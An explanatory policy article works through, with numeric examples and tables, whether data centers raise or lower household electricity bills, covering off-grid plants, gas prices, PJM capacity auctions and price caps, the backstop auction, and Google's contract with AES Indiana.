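Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, mostly for power lines and plants it has already built, and sells 10 TWh. It has to charge an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A data center then starts buying 2 TWh a year, and the new average depends on how much the utility spends to serve it:

| Cost the data center adds per year | Total cost | Total sales | Average price per kilowatt-hour |
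|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.1 billion | 12 TWh | 9.2 cents |
| $200 million | $1.2 billion | 12 TWh | 10 cents |
| $400 million | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents |
| Nothing, because it is off-grid | $1 billion | 10 TWh | 10 cents |

At the average price, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would save $83 in the first case and pay $167 more in the third. The break-even cost of serving the data center is $200 million because that is 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour it buys, the same as the old average. A new customer lowers the average only if serving it costs less per kilowatt-hour than serving everyone else did.

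Edward Burgess argued in Utility Dive on 12 November 2026 that growing electricity sales should lower rates. Recent history gives this argument some support. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to see prices fall after inflation. But this pattern may not last, because many regions had spare capacity in those years. A utility with spare plants and lines can serve new customers cheaply, while one that has to build at today's prices may not be able to.

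The average cost of supply can also fall without helping households. A long-term plan from the utility AES Indiana showed that data centers would greatly increase the system's total cost but lower the average cost of supply. OUCC, Indiana's official advocate for utility customers, reviewed the plan and worried that customers might not share the reduction evenly.

Suppose regulators in the example charge the data center exactly the costs it adds, whether that is $100 million or $400 million. Everyone else still has to cover $1 billion with 10 TWh of purchases, so their price stays at 10 cents. The Pledge promises roughly this, so even if every company kept it, bills would hold steady rather than fall. To bring bills down, a data center has to pay more than the costs it adds. If it adds $100 million of costs but pays the old 10-cent price, it pays $100 million more than the costs it adds, and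 the price for everyone else falls to 9 cents.

An off-grid data center can't make that contribution. It also can't leave other customers paying for equipment the utility bought to serve it, unless it starts on the grid and leaves later. If the utility still owed $100 million a year for that equipment when the data center left, the remaining customers would pay 11 cents.

### What a private plant removes and what it leaves

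A data center can affect other people's bills in several ways, and a private plant deals with only some of them.

| Source of higher bills | Off-grid plant | Private plant with a grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| Local lines and substations | Removes it | Leaves it, unless the company pays |
| Regional transmission | Removes it | Reduces it if the company limits what it draws |
| Shortage of capacity | Removes the new demand | Helps if the plant is new and dependable |
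| Price of gas | Leaves it, and may make it worse | Leaves it, and may make it worse |
| Competition for turbines and workers | Leaves it, and may make it worse | Leaves it, and may make it worse |

A data center that burns gas can raise household bills even if it has no connection to the grid, because its gas comes from the same market that supplies grid power plants and home furnaces. A combined-cycle plant that is 55% efficient needs about 6.2 million British thermal units of gas per megawatt-hour. If the price of gas rises by $1 per million units, the plant's electricity costs 0.6 cents more per kilowatt-hour to make. In regional electricity markets, the most expensive plant needed at any moment, often a gas plant, sets the price for all plants. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year could pay up to $62 more for electricity, and would also pay more for heating if it heats with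 gas.

The private plants now running are too small to move the national gas price much. If they were all simple turbines running at 60% of full output, 4 GW would burn about 0.5 billion cubic feet a day, out of national production of a little over 100 billion. But 100 GW would burn about 12 billion. Drillers would produce more to meet that demand, though pipelines take longer to build than wells.

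A data center on the grid would also cause power plants to burn more gas. The difference is efficiency, since a simple turbine needs about 45% more gas than a combined-cycle plant to produce the same electricity. The concern about prices extends beyond off-grid sites. Citizens Action Coalition's *Citizen Power* (2026) warns of higher gas and electricity prices from a plant that the Indiana utility NIPSCO is building for Amazon.

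Utilities and data centers compete for scarce turbines. If the utility in the example needs a 300 MW combined-cycle plant, and this competition raises the price from $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt, which is within the range of quotes Lazard has seen, the plant will cost $210 million more. Over 20 years at 7.7% interest, that is about $21 million a year, or 0.2 cents for every kilowatt-hour the utility's original customers buy.

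Private plants can worsen this shortage because each one needs its own spare machines, while power plants on the grid back one another up. Piston engines and fuel cells add less to the shortage because utilities rarely want them and different factories make them. Data centers and utilities also compete for electricians and engineers, whether the electricity goes to a data center or to the grid.

### Capacity prices in PJM

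A private plant could help households most by reducing what they pay for capacity. PJM buys capacity in advance at auctions, based on a forecast of peak demand, and pays almost every plant the same daily price for each megawatt it promises to have available. Utilities and other suppliers pass the cost on to their customers.

That price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 in a single auction and has stayed high, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026). The table below applies the price to a household that uses 2 kilowatts when system demand peaks. The uncapped prices are simulations reported in OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*.

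| Year starting in June | Price per MW-day | Yearly cost for 2 kilowatts | Price per MW-day without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $21 | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $197 | – |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $240 | $388.57 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $243 | $529.80 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $237 | $554.72 |

Many households won't pay exactly these amounts, because some utilities own power plants or have long contracts that protect them from the auction price. PJM (2025) expected the increase in that price from $269.92 to $329.17 to add 1.5–5% to some customers' bills. Capacity is also only part of the cost of wholesale power. Utility Dive reported that this cost rose 54% in PJM in 2025, to $67 billion.

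The cap came from an agreement between PJM and Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania. FERC extended it in April 2026 to give PJM time to redesign the market (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension*, 2026). The cap saves customers money now but doesn't add any electricity supply. In July's auction, PJM (2026) bought only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones. New Jersey's investigators found that investors were wary because nobody knows how much data center demand there will be or what PJM's new rules will be.

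PJM ended up 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, the capacity it needs to keep expected shortages to one every ten years. It still has 14.7% more capacity than its forecast of peak demand, so the shortfall doesn't mean that blackouts are likely in 2028. But PJM has less spare capacity to cover a cold snap or a run of breakdowns.

### How much of the increase comes from data centers?

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates the effect of data centers by comparing the auction results with what they would have been without data center demand. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July auction, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges, or 46%.

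For the previous auction, Monitoring Analytics (2026) found that data centers had increased revenues by 65.5%. This percentage measures the same kind of effect but looks much larger because it compares the extra $6.5 billion with the $9.9 billion that customers would have paid without data centers. The extra amount is 40% of the actual total of $16.4 billion.

These sums are so large because new demand raises the price of all the capacity PJM buys. Suppose customers need 130,000 MW at $200 per megawatt-day, and data centers then add 5,000 MW and push the price to $325:

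- Before the data centers arrive, everyone else pays $26 million a day.
- Afterwards, everyone else pays $42.3 million a day.
- The data centers pay $1.6 million a day.

The data centers in this example pay the full market price for everything they use, yet other customers pay $16 million a day more than before. That is why Bowring said companies can't keep the Pledge in PJM under its current rules, even if they are willing to cover their own costs.

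If the data centers brought 5,000 MW of new plants with them, supply would rise with demand and the price could stay near $200. The market monitor has recommended that PJM require new data centers to bring their own plants. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor said that under that rule the effect of uncertain data center forecasts on other customers "would be limited or eliminated", although existing data centers would still affect prices.

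The best evidence for Trump's idea comes from the December 2025 auction, where data centers that hadn't been built yet accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that Monitoring Analytics attributed to data centers (Utility Dive). In principle, requiring them to bring new power plants could have avoided about 95% of that cost.

In practice it would avoid less. The plants would have to be new, rather than taken from the existing supply, and ready when the data centers open. The estimate also can't show exactly how the market would have looked without data centers, because lower prices might have led some old power plants to close.

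Amazon's huge plant in Pecos County, Texas, won't make capacity cheaper for a household in New Jersey, because Texas is outside PJM and its main grid doesn't buy capacity in this way.

### The emergency auction

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states proposed that PJM hold an emergency auction to award long-term contracts to new power plants. Technology companies would pay for the contracts. Some of the governors were Democrats, so the proposal had broader political support than the later Pledge.

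PJM's board told its staff to start work on the idea. The White House wanted an auction by September 2026, but PJM planned one for March 2027. In April, FERC's commissioners criticized the delay (Energy Central's *PJM Continues Grasping at Straws on Reliability Shortfalls, Co-Located AI Generation*), and PJM moved the auction up to September.

The plan it filed on 31 July offered contracts of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, according to the American Public Power Association. That is almost exactly what PJM estimated its July auction would have cost without the cap. PJM wanted to buy up to 6,831 MW, minus any new supply that data centers and utilities arranged themselves. At the highest price, the full amount would cost:

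6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $1.4 billion a year

If everyone in PJM's region shared that equally, it would come to about $21 a person. The January proposal was mainly about whether households or technology companies would pay, but PJM left much of that decision to the states. PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

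PJM had a legal reason for this approach, since states control retail rates. But if a state did nothing, its utilities could have spread the cost across all their customers. FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction just before bidding was due to open on 30 September (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). The Energy Department backed FERC and asked for a purchase that would make large users pay but still let them "build, bring, or buy" their own capacity (Department of Energy (2026), in *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*).

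PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October. Bidding would open on 1 March 2027, and PJM would announce the winners on 10 May (Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026)). After a year of White House pressure, the auction is again planned for March, the month PJM originally wanted.

It may also be much smaller. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, less than a tenth of the original target, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from data centers and other large customers (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A smaller purchase reduces the risk of making households pay for plants nobody needs, but the lower forecasts also suggest that the July auction may have charged them for data centers that won't arrive on time, if at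 all.

### Google's deal with AES Indiana

Who pays is easier to see when a utility signs a contract with one data center, but some costs are still hard to trace. On 7 October 2026, Indiana's regulators approved AES Indiana's plan to serve a Google data center in Monrovia, southwest of Indianapolis. The companies and regulators say Google will pay the full cost of the $737 million project (Cassel, 2026, *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia*).

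AES Indiana promises that bills will be lower than they would have been without Google. Its *HEA 1007 filing ensures that Google pays for 100 percent* (2026) projects savings of more than $770 million for existing customers over 15 years. The utility expects these savings because Google would help pay for a system that other customers already have to support, which is also why the average fell in the example above.

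But the $770 million depends on Google using as much power as the utility forecasts. At the minimum level of demand, Google would contribute only about $300 million, according to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*. Spread evenly over 15 years, the two figures come to about $51 million and $20 million a year. Even the higher figure wouldn't offset the $71 million rate increase that regulators had approved for AES Indiana in June.

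The main dispute is about transmission. Cassel reported that a consumer group feared other customers might have to pay for $74 million of upgrades. Citizens Action Coalition asked regulators to make the data center pay for all upgrades to the wider network, even if it closes early.

A substation at a Google data center clearly exists because of Google. A stronger line 50 miles away might also carry power to a factory, replace equipment that was due to wear out, and make blackouts less likely in a neighboring state. In *Are data centers really paying their share?*, Paullin (2026) explains that local projects are fairly easy to trace to a particular data center, but it is harder to determine who benefits from regional upgrades and how to divide their cost between jurisdictions. Google could pay everything its contract requires and still leave others to pay for part of these upgrades.

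The deal seems small enough in disputed costs that other customers could still benefit, even if they paid the whole $74 million. Over 15 years at 7.7% interest, that would cost them about $8.5 million a year. Google would contribute more than twice as much at minimum demand, if the utility's figures are right and Google stays for the full term. If so, the dispute is mostly about how much households gain, and whether Google should get the upgrades at their expense.

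Even a gain may not reach households quickly. Regulators usually set rates based on a forecast of the utility's costs and sales. If a new data center then pushes sales above the forecast, the utility can keep much of the extra profit until regulators set new rates. Citizens Action Coalition asked for a rule that would return this profit to customers through a charge adjusted every three months.

It also persuaded the regulators to reopen the rate case they had decided in June, a step its program director, Ben Inskeep, called "very unusual". The group says AES Indiana had played down the chance that a large data center would arrive, according to Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026).

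Another Indiana utility has proposed cutting rates by $59 million because its revenue from data centers and other large customers has increased. The cut could save households about $100 a year (Tom's Hardware's *Indiana power provider proposes $59 million rate cut for state*). This is some of the clearest evidence for Trump's prediction that bills could fall. But the savings come from selling more electricity to large customers, so they would shrink if data centers left the grid.

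### Could bills rise by 40%?

The consulting firm ICF estimated that growing demand for electricity could raise monthly bills by 15–40% by 2030. Boak and Daly's Associated Press story ran in Fortune in July with a headline that used the top of that range, that bills could jump 40%.

The estimate covers growing demand in general, so the 40% isn't what data centers alone will add. A national range also hides large differences between regions short of capacity and those with plenty.

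Over four years, ICF's range works out to an increase of 3.6–8.8% a year. Prices had risen by 6.3% in the year before the March signing, and four more years at that rate would raise them by 28%, near the middle of ICF's range. The forecast is therefore less dramatic than the headline suggests.

Private plants could reduce the part of the increase in household bills that comes from data centers. They would not lower the cost of repairing storm damage or replacing old power lines, which households pay for in any case. Bills could therefore keep rising even if the Pledge worked as intended, which would make it hard for voters to tell whether it had.

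### Should data centers stay on the grid?

Supporters of the Pledge believe data centers can cover their own costs and also strengthen the grid. The White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* quotes utility executives and governors who make this case. Vincent Sorgi, who runs the utility PPL, said its utilities were early to adopt enforceable rates that protect existing customers. The Republican Governors Association said the AI boom "should cut your power bill, not spike it".

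The executives' best argument is that growth can pay for improvements that everyone uses. But most of them run companies that profit from building more power plants and lines, and the utilities among those companies mainly want data centers as customers. Their argument supports good contracts more than private power plants.

Critics doubt that a voluntary promise can keep household bills down. Energy experts told Colman and colleagues that the Pledge was unlikely to protect consumers from all the price increases that data centers cause. Talabong and Paullin reported in *Big Tech Signs Trump Data Center Pledge* (2026) that the Pledge was unlikely to bring immediate relief on bills.

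Pomerantz, who writes about utilities, wants data centers to stay on the grid. He argues that they can lower other customers' rates if regulators set the right terms. He would offer them faster connections if they pay in ways that benefit all ratepayers. He expects utilities to resist at least as strongly as data center developers, because the changes would threaten the utilities' profits.

He also acknowledges that the current system can work badly. Alabama Power told regulators that its contracts with data centers would protect other customers, but it blacked out every important term and number. Its proposed rules would give regulators 45 days to examine a contract, which would then take effect unless they rejected it. In Indiana, Citizens Action Coalition reviewed NIPSCO's confidential deal with Amazon and calculated that Amazon would pay about $2 billion less for transmission than it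 would at the rates steel mills pay.

The White House has a good reply to Pomerantz in regions that are short of power. A data center that joins PJM now without bringing new supply raises capacity prices for 67 million people, and what it pays toward fixed costs may not offset that increase. An off-grid plant would avoid raising those prices. Pomerantz has the better argument where a utility has spare capacity, because an off-grid data center doesn't help pay the utility's fixed costs and still competes for gas and turbines.

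A data center that builds its own plant and stays connected to the grid could add supply, help pay for the grid and, as Trump suggested, sell power during shortages. Households would benefit only if the company paid for the grid upgrades and backup power it needed, which depends on its contract and rates.

Bowring's proposal for PJM comes close to this. Data centers would first try to arrange their own generation. PJM would hold separate auctions for those that couldn't, and those data centers would pay for the capacity under 15-year contracts. Other customers would no longer pay a higher price because of data centers that might never open. The companies would take on more of the risk but would also get a dependable supply.

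States can act without waiting for PJM. Florida passed a law in May that Governor DeSantis said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses. Dozens of other legislatures and utility commissions have taken steps to make data centers pay. In California, though, the industry is opposing a bill meant to protect consumers from such costs. Matthew Freedman of the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, told Boak and Daly that the opponents included companies that had signed the Pledge.
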